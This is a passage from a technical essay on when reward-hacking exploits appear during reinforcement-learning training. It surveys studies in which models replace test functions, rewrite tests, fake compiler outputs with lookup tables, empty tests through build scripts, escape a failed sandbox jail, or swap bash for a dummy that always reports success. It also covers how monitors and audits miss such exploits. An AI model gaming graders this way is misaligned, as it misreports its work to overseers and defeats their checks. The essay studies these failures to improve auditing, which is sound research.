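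Exploits with several steps are also harder to learn, because a partial exploit usually earns nothing extra. A policy that plants the 1 but lets the test script finish gets its true score, after spending some effort on a useless file. If the other attempts did better, the update makes planting files less likely. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) proves that something similar can happen even without sampling noise. In a long chain of states, the policy's score for the best action in later states keeps falling early in training, and stays the lowest of the options until the policy has made progress on the states that those later states depend on.

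Random sampling can make the loss of a rare exploit permanent. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) analyses natural policy gradient on a choice between two options, with a fixed baseline (a value subtracted from each reward). With some baselines, the policy has a positive probability of picking the worse option forever. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) finds the same risk in algorithms that respond too strongly to repeated samples of one action, because a long enough run of an inferior action can stop the policy from ever sampling the others again. Natural policy gradient spreads a rare exploit fastest in the table of growth times, but with real samples it can also lose the exploit permanently.

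Plain policy gradient is safer in theory. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that it converges to the best option even with sampled updates, but also notes that a bad starting policy can leave it on long plateaus. Convergence can be too slow for the guarantee to matter. For exact gradients, Mei and colleagues show that after t steps the policy's expected reward falls short of the best option's by at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best option has had during training. If c is one in 10,000, this bound is not useful before 100 million steps, and Xiaomi's run, like any real one, stops long before that.

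In one run by Lyu and colleagues, a language model lost the better of two seeded exploits. The judge accepted that exploit on about 90% of problems and the other on about 61%. The less reliable exploit took over first because the policy produced it more often. In most of their runs of this kind, the more reliable exploit later replaced it, but in this run the policy had stopped producing the more reliable one, and the weaker exploit remained in place to the end. This was a single run of 300 steps, so it is weak evidence of how often large runs lose exploits.

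Developers can add an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over many options, to keep the policy's choices varied. Mei and colleagues prove that this speeds up learning in their setting, with an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of updates t instead of in proportion to 1/t. It would presumably also keep the policy sampling rare exploits. A tight top-p threshold does the opposite, since an exploit that falls below the cut-off is no longer sampled unless other updates raise its probability again.

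Two training runs that start from the same policy may therefore lead it to learn different exploits in the same environments, and a flaw that the policy never exploits in one run can be exploited in another.

### Where the simple model breaks down

The two-option model gives the right shape for the curve, but its time units do not correspond to training steps. When p₀ is one in 10,000, the times under plain and natural policy gradient differ by a factor of about 1,000, and developers of large models use neither method in pure form. Before its large run, Xiaomi switched most of its model's weights to training with a variant of Muon, an optimiser that reshapes the gradient before applying it.

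An exploit's growth still depends on p² when advantages are group-relative. When p is far below one in 16, an exploit on an unsolved task is almost always alone in its group, and its score rises in proportion to p√15. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes early growth about four times as fast as subtracting the average alone, but an exploit that is ten times rarer still takes about ten times as long to become common. This fits Lyu and colleagues' results, in which the number of steps before exploiting set in was roughly inversely proportional to how often the starting policy earned reward from the exploit.

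An exploit is also a long series of choices, and the update reinforces all of them. In the earlier four-step exploit, the policy takes each step with a probability of one in 100. If a rewarded rollout doubles each of those probabilities, the probability of the whole exploit, p, rises 16-fold. An exploit with many steps is much harder to find by chance, but it can become common faster once the policy has found it.

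The model also uses a single p and a single Δ, while in real training both differ between tasks and change as the policy improves. Deng and colleagues found that policies with a higher hacking rate before training sometimes took longer to reach widespread hacking than policies with a lower rate. Repeated runs with the same settings also reached it at different steps. Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the chance of a correct solution, a hack or some other result for each problem separately, draws random batches, and lets the rewards on one problem change the behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11%, against 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of the larger model. The simulator needs a starting rate for each behaviour, which has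 to be guessed for an exploit that the starting policy never samples.

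## Exploits that need a long episode or a changed file system

A policy cannot use an exploit until it reaches the environment state the exploit requires. For example, exploiting a writable results file might require a project that compiles and a test script that runs to its last line. A policy often fails before that point early in training, but ordinary training teaches it to get there because the legitimate solution passes through the same state.

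### Six steps in a row

Suppose an exploit needs six steps in a row, and the starting policy takes each one with probability 0.1 once it has taken the ones before. Then p₀ is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If training on honest solutions raises the probability of each step to 0.5, p becomes 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, which is about 15,600 times higher, even though the policy has never earned a reward for the exploit. The table shows the values in between, with the expected number of exploits in a training step of 25,088 rollouts, as in Xiaomi's run.

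| Probability of each step | Exploit probability p | Exploits per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 15,625 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 1,372 | 18 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 244 | 103 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 64 | 392 |

Small gains add up quickly over six steps. Raising each probability from 0.1 to 0.112 is enough to double p.

The results-file exploit has six steps if building the project and running the tests count as the first two. The agent learns those two through honest debugging, which may also lead it to the file and its purpose. But no honest solution requires planting the 1 or stopping the script. If these two steps stay at a probability of 0.1 while the other four rise to 0.5, p becomes 1 in 1,600, and a training step of Xiaomi's size would contain about 16 exploits.

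It helps to split p into two factors:

p = P(the rollout reaches the state) × P(the policy uses the exploit once it is there)

An audit can find no exploits either because the policy rarely works out what the file is for or because it rarely exploits the file once it has. With the starting probabilities of 0.1, one rollout in 10,000 works out what the file is for. An audit of 1,000 rollouts then has a 90% chance of containing no such rollout, in which case it would find no exploits even if the policy planted the 1 every time it understood the file. If five rollouts understood the file and none exploited it, the auditor could only conclude that the policy probably exploits the file less than 45% of the time when it understands it.

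Measuring each step separately and multiplying the averages can also mislead. Suppose an exploit needs six steps, and the policy takes each step with probability 0.2 on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average for each step is 0.1, so multiplying the averages gives a rate of one in a million. The true rate over all tasks is about one in 31,000, because the policy can take every step on the same half of the tasks.

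### Time and token limits that rise during training

A limit on time, tokens or tool calls prevents long exploits in training, as it does in an audit. Developers often start with a low limit and raise it as the policy improves, so the timing of those increases determines the earliest training step at which a long exploit can occur.

Zarov and colleagues gave each rollout of Avalon-M1 two hours at the start of training and raised the limit steadily to just over five hours at step 200, so that the policy would learn from short rollouts before long ones. An exploit that took four hours to prepare was therefore impossible until about step 130. They also favoured environments that reward partial progress, such as the share of tests passed, so that the policy could still learn from rollouts that ran out of time.

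Some developers raise episode limits in response to the policy's behaviour. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve maths problems with tools, raises its limits when more than 10% of rollouts hit them. The tool-call limit went from 48 to 72 at step 140 and to 96 at step 320, so an exploit that needed 60 tool calls could not have appeared before step 140. The context limit rose from 48,000 tokens to 72,000 at step 120 and to 96,000 at step 280.

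*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes raising a reasoning model's output limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in five stages. One signal for the next increase was that the longest 1% of outputs were close to the current limit. Failed attempts grew longer much faster than successful ones and often reached the limit first. If the same is true of agents, honest work is failing in many of the rollouts long enough for a slow exploit. Few other rollouts in the group would then earn reward, so an exploit that succeeds would get a large group-relative advantage.

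Rollouts can get shorter during training and then longer again. The schedule in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) raises the token limit from 24,000 to 32,000 and then 40,000, and the first stage is used to shorten the model's reasoning. Before that stage, 15–20% of attempts on a set of competition maths problems hit a 32,000-token limit. The last stage encourages longer reasoning again. Under such a schedule, an exploit that needs a long rollout could become rarer and then more common even if it never earned any reward.

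Giving the starting policy the final limit does not solve the auditor's problem, because an untrained policy given five hours may stop after twenty minutes. In *Long-MDR* (2026), the limit for a research agent rose in stages to 75 tool turns, and the agent used its tools more in the later parts of the run. A comparison run that allowed 75 turns from the start had about the same early validation scores as a 25-turn run, and its scores got worse with more training. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because the comparison run trained the policy by distillation, which makes a model imitate a teacher.

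The limit can also be lower in training than in later use. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), coding agents had at most 60 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context in training, but 150 turns and twice the context in evaluation. An exploit that takes 100 turns could never earn a reward during that training, but the trained policy might still use it in evaluation.

Existing models sometimes turn to exploits late in an episode. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested nine models on 20 software tasks that can take hours, then used a language model to search 1,300 rollouts for signs of cheating. Several exploit attempts needed 30 to 40 steps or more. In one rollout, GPT-5.5 was building a C compiler when, at about step 513, it stopped adding language features and began to produce hand-written outputs that matched the visible tests. An audit limited to the first 500 steps would have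 missed this exploit.

The graders caught this exploit and all the others, so none earned a reward, and training with these graders would have discouraged such exploits. The exploits used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest rollouts on the same tasks, which suggests that an agent would save a lot of work whenever a grader failed to catch one.

### Curricula and harder tasks

A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks the policy trains on at each stage. If the policy rarely gets a certain kind of task early in training, it has few chances to exploit the flaws in those tasks at that stage.

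Zarov and colleagues chose environments according to how fast their average rewards were changing. The probability of choosing environment i was proportional to

exp(|gᵢ| / 0.1)

where gᵢ is a smoothed trend in the environment's average reward, scaled by how much that reward usually varies. An environment where the policy always scores zero has no trend. An environment with a trend of 0.1 gets about 2.7 times as many rollouts. A flaw in an environment that is too hard for the early policy therefore gets relatively few rollouts at first. If some rollouts then start to earn reward there, by honest work or by an exploit, the average rises and the environment gets more of them. When the exploit works nearly every time, the average levels off and the environment's share falls again. The trend covers about 140 steps, so these shifts would be slow in a run of 200 steps.

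Within each environment, the sampler drew every task once before repeating any. After that, it favoured tasks whose last few groups had large advantages. A task scores zero on this measure if all 16 attempts fail. A single rewarded exploit raises it above every such task, so the policy gets the flawed task again sooner than it would under uniform sampling, which the earlier estimate for a flaw in one task assumed. This matters most in small environments, where the run finishes all the tasks and starts repeating them. The run used only 30,509 distinct tasks out of about 2.2 million, so the policy never encountered the great majority of tasks or their flaws.

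Some environments were added to the run late, when other developers released them. The delay before the policy exploits a flaw in one of them is measured from the day that environment was added.

Models that rarely cheat on short tasks also do so more often on longer and harder ones. Thaman linked tasks into chains, where each task needs files from the previous one. In chains of five, the average exploit rate was 8.1% for the main tasks and 2.3% for a set of small, simple ones. Models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited harder variants more often. Thaman argues that the models' training suppresses exploiting only while the honest solution remains manageable. The samples were small, with five chains per length for each model.

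*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar effect of size on 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Agents could see only one of two sets of tests, and the researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, this gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap does not measure deliberate exploiting alone, because it was larger for weaker models and includes honest but incomplete work, such as features that pass their own tests but fail in combination.

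Thaman and Zhao and colleagues compared tasks while keeping the models fixed. Their results suggest that a curriculum that moves to longer tasks can raise the exploit rate even if the policy's inclination to exploit stays the same.

### Skills the policy needs before it can reach the flaw

Some parts of a grader run only after a submission has passed earlier stages. If the code does not compile, the grader scores it zero without running it. A policy therefore cannot exploit a flaw in how the grader runs programs until it can write code that compiles.

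In several Avalon-M1 environments, agents must build a program from scratch in a given language, and hidden tests grade the result. In one, the agents had to write a Redis server (a kind of database) in Rust, but they submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python.

Two faults made this possible. The grader was supposed to run the submission in a jail, a restricted space where it could not use other programs. The tool that sets up the jail failed inside the training sandbox, and the grader continued without it and gave no warning, so the submission ran with full administrator rights and access to the whole file system. The sandbox also contained a copy of Python outside the directories that the shell searches for commands, so an auditor who typed "python" to check for it would have got an error.

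To use this exploit, the agents need a Rust program that compiles, the location of the Python copy, and a Python server good enough to pass the tests. An early policy may not be able to write Rust that compiles. A quick test would not detect the missing jail, because a correct Rust server gets the same score with or without it and an empty submission gets zero either way. Only a submission that tries to start another program would reveal that the jail is missing.

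The C compiler environment had a subtler flaw. The agents could see the public test programs and had access to gcc, a standard C compiler, which their own compiler needed for the final stages of producing a program. They could therefore run gcc on every public test and record the right answers. The designers had expected such lookup tables, so the grader also tested each submission on altered copies of the programs, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing.

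One agent built a table of gcc's answers that still worked when a program's names, comments or spacing changed. It split each program into tokens, replaced every name with a placeholder, removed comments and spacing, and looked up the answer using a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest compiler.

A policy needs a fair amount of skill to build this table. It has to process the whole test collection with gcc, write code that splits C programs into tokens, and allow for the kinds of change the grader makes. Splitting a program into tokens is also the first stage of a genuine compiler, so honest training on the task teaches part of the exploit. A simpler table keyed on the exact text of each program would fail on the altered copies, and an auditor who tried one as a quick test might conclude that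 the defence worked. When Zarov and colleagues added changes that altered the tokens, such as extra brackets and constants written in another form, the token-based table failed on 98.6% of programs.

Another C compiler produced programs that called gcc. This worked because the grader ran the compiler inside the jail but linked and ran its output outside. A submission could exploit this gap only once it could produce a working program.

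Strong models can sometimes find such exploits without training on the environment. One agent tested by Zhao and colleagues wrote a 2,900-line compiler that was really a table of memorised test inputs.

### Files left by earlier actions

An agent also changes its environment as it works. It creates files, installs packages and builds programs, and some of these changes allow exploits that were impossible when the rollout began.

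In the running example, the results file does not exist until the test script runs, so an auditor who lists the files in a fresh sandbox will not find it.

The Avalon-M1 test runner had a real flaw of this type because it read back a reward file planted by the agent. The agent had to create the file during the rollout, so a quick test with the reference solution or an empty submission would miss the flaw, as in the running example. The agents also had administrator rights, so ordinary file permissions inside the sandbox would have offered little protection.

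The planted file, the Python-based Redis server and the lookup table all needed a state that a weak policy would struggle to reach, but the published evidence does not show how late in the run they began. Zarov and colleagues do not give the training step at which each first appeared, and say only that the Redis server was the first case they found of agents handing a from-scratch build to another program.

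Most rollouts in the Avalon-M1 run involved several agents, which makes it easier to discover a useful file. One agent could hire up to eight others, and they all shared files and a message board. If each of nine agents has an independent 10% chance of noticing the results file, the chance that at least one notices it is 61%, and that agent can tell the rest. In an audit with a single agent, the agent would notice the file in only 10% of rollouts.

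Chained tasks give agents another way to misuse their own files. In one of Thaman's chains, the agent finds the unusual period in a service log and saves it to a file. The next task uses that period to select records, and the one after that uses the selected records. An agent can skip the slow first part by making up a plausible file, which was the most common kind of exploit in the chains. An auditor who checks each task separately, with correct input files, gives the agent no chance to do this. Thaman's grader recalculated each intermediate result, so made-up files did not pass.

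A file the agent writes can also take effect after the agent has finished. In one *SWE-Marathon* task, to rewrite a large program in Rust, the grader restored the original test files and then started the build. Rust projects can include a script that runs automatically during a build. The agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote one that emptied the restored tests and added 3,005 dummy tests. It chose this plan after about 25 steps, when it decided that doing the task honestly was not feasible. The exploit depends on the order of events inside the grader, so an auditor who only checks that the grader restores the test files will miss it. The grader caught this attempt in another way and gave it no reward.

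One defence is to discard the agent's file system. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, the agent submits only a patch (a list of changes to the source code), which the grader applies in a fresh container before running the tests there. This would remove a planted results file, but a harmful build script could remain if it was part of the patch.

### Box surfing after 380 million episodes

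The clearest record of a physics exploit appearing late in a very long run comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents. Hiders scored 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers scored the opposite. The playing area contained boxes and ramps that the agents could move or lock in place, and hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. Agents got no direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

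At first, the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. Ten million episodes later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers started to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box from the ramp, and ride it to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. It was possible because agents could push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held on to it could move the box too. The hiders eventually responded by locking all the boxes before building a shelter.

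The flaw in the movement rules existed throughout training, but for hundreds of millions of episodes the seekers had little reason to use it. Before the hiders built shelters, seekers could walk up to them. After that, seekers could carry a ramp to the shelter, which is simpler than surfing, until the hiders learned to lock the ramps far away. Box surfing became worth learning only after both teams had changed their strategies. By then the seekers also knew how to climb ramps, which surfing requires.

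OpenAI wrote that the agents had found strategies "some of which we did not know our environment supported". A test that stopped at 110 million episodes would have covered every strategy the researchers expected but missed the surfing, which appeared 270 million episodes later.

Testing in a simpler version of the game could also have missed the surfing exploit. When Baker and colleagues removed the random walls and rooms, the agents went through two or four stages, depending on the other settings, and never learned to surf. Runs with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never got as far as locking the ramps, while runs with the standard batch of 64,000 got there after about 132 million episodes and 34 hours.

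The same agents found other faults in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes an early version of the game with no outer boundary. Hiders picked up a wall and ran from the seekers indefinitely, keeping the wall between them. The researchers then added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it. In another case, hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at a certain angle. Baker and colleagues give no episode counts for these exploits, so they may have appeared early.

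The seekers that used box surfing really did find the hiders, so their reward was accurate, unlike the reward for a planted results file. The fault was in the physics. The software equivalent would be a program that does pass its tests, but by using something the designers forgot to remove from the sandbox.

The episode counts also poorly predict how much training language models need. Baker and colleagues' agents started from random weights and had to learn what boxes were for. *AgentGarten* (2026) repeated a version of the game with one hider and one seeker, both controlled by models that already had general knowledge and kept written notes on what worked. These agents quickly learned to use objects in several steps, without the long trial and error of the 2019 run. A language model that starts a coding task already knows what a test script is, and may need far fewer rollouts to reach the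 state in which an exploit becomes useful.

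## Experiments that record when exploiting begins

Researchers can tell when an exploit begins only if they know which behavior to count. Some therefore plant a flaw in an environment, or choose a flaw they already understand, and measure how many rollouts exploit it at each training step. They also need a check that the policy cannot influence, such as a second set of tests, to tell exploits from legitimate solutions.

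### A test function the model can replace

In December 2025, a group of researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. For each problem, the grader called a function named run_tests(), which held the test cases. If the model's code defined a function of the same name, the new definition replaced the grader's, so a policy could pass by writing a run_tests() that checked nothing. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that the model could redefine it. Engineers could easily leave the same flaw in a real environment, for instance by loading the tests before they run the model's code.

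An answer earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, each with 256 rollouts (16 on each of 16 problems). The researchers counted an answer as an exploit if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers. An audit of four answers would have had a 0.4% chance of including an attempt, and an audit of 1,000 a 59% chance. The model began to exploit the flaw after about 80 to 100 training steps. By the end of training, it exploited the flaw in about 79% of its answers to held-out problems, averaged over three runs. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. Models trained without the flaw almost never did either.

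The wait for a first attempt explains little of the delay. At a constant rate of 0.09%, the policy would make its first attempt after about four steps on average and about 18 attempts by step 80. Most of the delay must come from slow growth after the first few rewards, as the growth equations predict when p is small.

The starting rate of 0.09% is uncertain. If the researchers measured it as they did for the trained models, with ten answers to each of their 113 test problems, it corresponds to one answer out of 1,130, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.5%.

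Correct answers that also replaced the tests affected how quickly exploiting took over, because they earned the full reward and each update reinforced the replacement along with the solution. In some runs, these answers later became rarer while outright exploits became more common, which means the policy was unlearning how to solve the problems.

In one variant, the researchers checked every answer against the real tests and removed all successful exploits from the updates. The rate of exploits still rose to 0.9%, although they had expected the removal to prevent exploiting entirely. Correct answers that replaced the tests stayed in the updates, and replacing the tests became more common. Rewarded rollouts that are not successful exploits can therefore raise p, at least when some of them already contain part of the exploit.

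A monitor that catches most exploits may only postpone the onset. In another variant, a simulated monitor caught 90% of exploits and deducted 3 points from each one it caught. A caught exploit kept its 0.5 points for formatting, the same as an ordinary wrong answer, and an uncaught one earned 3.5. An exploit therefore earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 points on average, still more than a wrong answer. In one run, the monitor missed a few exploits at around step 50, and by step 100 about 20% of rollouts contained an exploit. The other runs with this monitor went differently.

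The researchers also tried two other prompts and two other flaws, running each once. Exploiting began within 200 steps every time. The lowest final rate of exploiting was about 21%, in the run with a prompt that explained in more detail what the test function should do.

### The same flaw with other starting models

Wu and Tang adapted this set-up for Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, and exploiting began much sooner in their runs. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely trained such models with automatically checked rewards, so that any exploiting would come from their own runs.

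The early attempts to replace run_tests() mostly failed because the new functions contained real test cases, which the model's own solution could not pass. These answers earned only the 0.5 points given for code that compiled. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly stopped replacing the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests again, this time with functions that only printed a message such as "All tests passed", and successful exploits soon dominated training. Each model showed this pattern in all five of its runs.

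After training, Phi-4-mini exploited the flaw on 99.9% of test problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 78.9%. Once the researchers closed the flaw, the two models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems. The same models trained without the flaw solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

The early replacements may not have been attempts to cheat. At step 5, the Llama model wrote a run_tests() with three plausible test cases for its own solution, as a careful programmer might. If that is typical, the policy developed the exploit from a harmless habit by replacing the test cases with a printed message. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts between steps 10 and 25 also taught the policies what kind of output would pass, though their data do not show this directly.

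The onset here depends on what counts as exploiting. The models replaced the tests from step 0, but began earning reward by doing so around step 25. Reading a handful of answers from either starting model would have revealed the replaced tests, but the rewards alone would have shown nothing unusual because the answers were failing.

Qwen3-4B took 80 to 100 steps to start exploiting the same flaw. Differences in training settings may explain part of the gap, but Qwen3-4B also exploited the flaw far less often before training. It replaced the tests in about one answer in 1,000, while the other two models did so in a large share of their first answers.

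### A judge with a known bias

In these experiments, exploiting began latest on tasks that a language model grades. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with one language model scoring each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. A second judge added 0.5 points whenever the answer had a certain irrelevant feature. The researchers recorded the two scores separately, so they could see when the policy was gaining from the bonus rather than from better answers.

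The researchers tested four features: certain words or phrases, polite closing remarks, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed three-part structure. They planted each in two sets of tasks, VerInstruct (following detailed instructions) and HealthBench (answering health questions). They defined onset as the first step at which the average gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature both exceeded their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. The ranges in the table show the earliest and latest of these results, so they do not measure variation between repeated runs.

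| Feature the judge rewarded | Tasks | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite closing | HealthBench | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Closing phrases like "feel free" | HealthBench | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Words like "empower" | VerInstruct | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Three-part structure | VerInstruct | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
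| Polite closing | VerInstruct | none | – | – |
| Three-part structure | HealthBench | none | – | – |

A run of 200 steps would have revealed only three of the eight biases. Wang and colleagues think that the two features the policy never exploited were too rare in those tasks, and that the policy might have exploited them in a much longer run.

The odds ratio in the last column compares good and bad answers from the first 60 steps. A value of 0.53 means that the odds of self-praise were about half as high among good answers as among the rest. Features with low ratios tended to have late onsets. The researchers' explanation is that training reinforces features that often accompany good answers and suppresses those that accompany bad ones. This fits the idea that updates from ordinary rollouts move p before the exploit earns much reward. But there are only six data points, and the feature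 with the highest ratio has only the third-earliest onset. The ratio also doesn't account for how common each feature was at the start, which is the main cause of delay in the growth equations.

Exploiting usually spread quickly once it began. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the three-part structure, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model directly for each feature, it produced the structure in only 66% of trials, compared with at least 95% for the others. An exploit that is hard for the model to carry out can therefore spread slowly even after the policy has discovered it.

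This slow case also shows how much onset can depend on the threshold. The three-part structure reached 20% prevalence at step 171, but exploiting began at step 301 under the combined definition and at step 443 under the strictest pair of thresholds.

A larger bonus brought the onset forward, but by less than the simplest growth equation predicts. With a bonus of 0.3, the HealthBench phrases reached 20% prevalence at step 139; with a bonus of 1.0, they reached it at step 80. In that equation, growth time is inversely proportional to the extra reward, so the growth time should have fallen to less than a third. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards probably explains some of the gap between the prediction and the result. For the three-part structure, the same increase in the bonus moved the step only from 171 to 169.

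### A few exploits in the fine-tuning data

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. If some of the examples contain an exploit, the policy has already learned it when reinforcement learning starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a simple number game to measure how this affects when exploiting begins.

The model must combine a few numbers into a formula that equals a target. It receives a problem file and a test file and returns edited versions of both. The reward depends on whether the returned test passes, so the model can earn it by solving the problem, rewriting the test so that it always passes, or changing the problem. In one rollout, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. The model could only reach 175, so it changed the target to 175. A separate check, which training never used, showed whether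 the formula solved the original problem.

The researchers first trained eight models of three to eight billion parameters on the game without any fine-tuning. Training made five passes over at most 4,000 problems, with eight rollouts per problem. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the flaw, and Qwen2.5-3B ended with an exploit rate of about 60%. The other six models got better at the game.

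Next, the researchers fine-tuned these six on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, after removing those that failed the test. This common way to clean such data also keeps successful exploits. When o4-mini could not find an answer, it sometimes rewrote the test, and about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining solutions were exploits of this kind.

All the models still started reinforcement learning with an exploit rate near zero, but within about 100 steps most were learning the exploit. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly exploited the flaw. When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and trained Qwen2.5-7B again, its exploit rate stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

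This last comparison is the clearest evidence that prior knowledge of an exploit makes a policy start using it earlier, because the two runs differed only in whether the fine-tuning data contained the exploits. The examples also influenced which exploit the policy used. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, always changed the target.

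An exploit learned in this way may not be hard to find in an audit. If the fine-tuned policy used the exploit about as often as it appeared in the training data, the starting rate would be 1.2%. That would look like zero on a graph, but an audit of 250 rollouts would have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

To test the effect of the share of exploits in the training data, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. Each model was slowest to start exploiting with the 5% share. For Llama-3.2-3B, the share changed only the timing, and the exploit rate reached about 80% in all three cases. The two Qwen models ended at about 19% and 40% with the 5% share, and at 45% to 52% with the 10% and 20% shares.

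The proportion of exploits in the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B exploited the flaw in under 20% of rollouts after fine-tuning on 15,599 examples that included nearly 200 exploits, but in about 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that included 100. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in the total amount of fine-tuning.

In the two models that learned the exploit without fine-tuning, exploiting began to rise quickly as honest performance levelled off. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that exploiting starts sooner when honest rewards are scarce. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, honest performance fell as exploiting rose.

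Training on the game also made the models exploit other tasks more often. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the researchers measured what share of the answers that passed the visible tests did so through an exploit, such as copying the expected outputs into the code. For Qwen3-8B, this share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 3% before any training to 38% at the end. The models had learned to rewrite tests in the game but copied expected outputs on HumanEval, so training had strengthened something more general than a single exploit. In a run with many environments, learning an exploit early in one could therefore make different exploits start earlier in others.

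### Flaws that a production run left unused

The experiments above used flaws that researchers had planted or chosen for small models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used environments from the company's own training. They knew that these environments were hackable, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not hacked them during its production training run.

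In the researchers' own training, the model did learn the hacks after they gave it text describing them and removed the easy tasks. Both changes should make exploiting begin sooner, because the descriptions raise p₀ and harder tasks leave fewer honest solutions to compete with the hacks. The researchers made the changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic reportedly struggled to get Claude to find such hacks without documents or prompts describing them, which suggests that knowing about the hacks mattered a good deal.

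An environment that one model trained on without exploiting it may therefore be unsafe for its successor. Newer models learn from text that includes published descriptions of reward hacking, and some of their fine-tuning data comes from models that already exploit graders. Either could raise p₀ for an old flaw in an unchanged environment.

Larger models can also discover exploits without being told about them. Researchers trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 this way on a varied set of hackable coding environments, and both found their first exploits fairly easily. In one group of environments, designed so that the policy could not overwrite the tests or write special cases for them, GPT-OSS eventually replaced the sandbox's bash program, which runs commands, with a dummy that always reported success. Kimi K2.5 never found the hacks in one of the other sets of tasks. It was less inclined to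 exploit graders at the start, but its training also went less smoothly.

### From short experiments to long runs

Most of these experiments are tiny compared with a production run. The December 2025 experiment used 51,200 rollouts per run, about as many as two steps of Xiaomi's training. Exploiting began at steps 80 to 100, after 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts, or about one Xiaomi step. The *Countdown-Code* runs used at most 160,000 rollouts, or about six Xiaomi steps. A large run samples far more rollouts between updates, so the step numbers from these experiments do not apply to it.

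The planted flaws were also easy to reach. In the LeetCode experiments, the prompt named the function that the policy had to replace. In *Countdown-Code*, the policy was given the test file and was supposed to return an edited copy. Each exploit took a single answer and did not require a long episode or files left by earlier actions. Khalifa and colleagues note that their environment does not cover exploits spread over many turns. These experiments therefore test how an exploit spreads once the policy can use it, but not how long training takes to bring the policy to the state where it can.

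Extrapolating from these runs to much rarer exploits gives implausible numbers. If the inverse relation that Lyu and colleagues found between starting rate and time to onset held for Qwen3-4B with the same training settings, the onset of an exploit ten times rarer than replacing the tests would come around step 800 to 1,000. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million would need more than 70,000 steps, far more than any of these runs, unless other updates raised its rate first.

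Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found earlier evidence that behaviour can change abruptly as agents improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents in four environments with flawed rewards and varied how capable the agents were, including by training them for longer. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and did worse at the real goal. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed in kind at a threshold and its true performance dropped sharply. A developer who saw only agents below the threshold would have had little warning of the drop.

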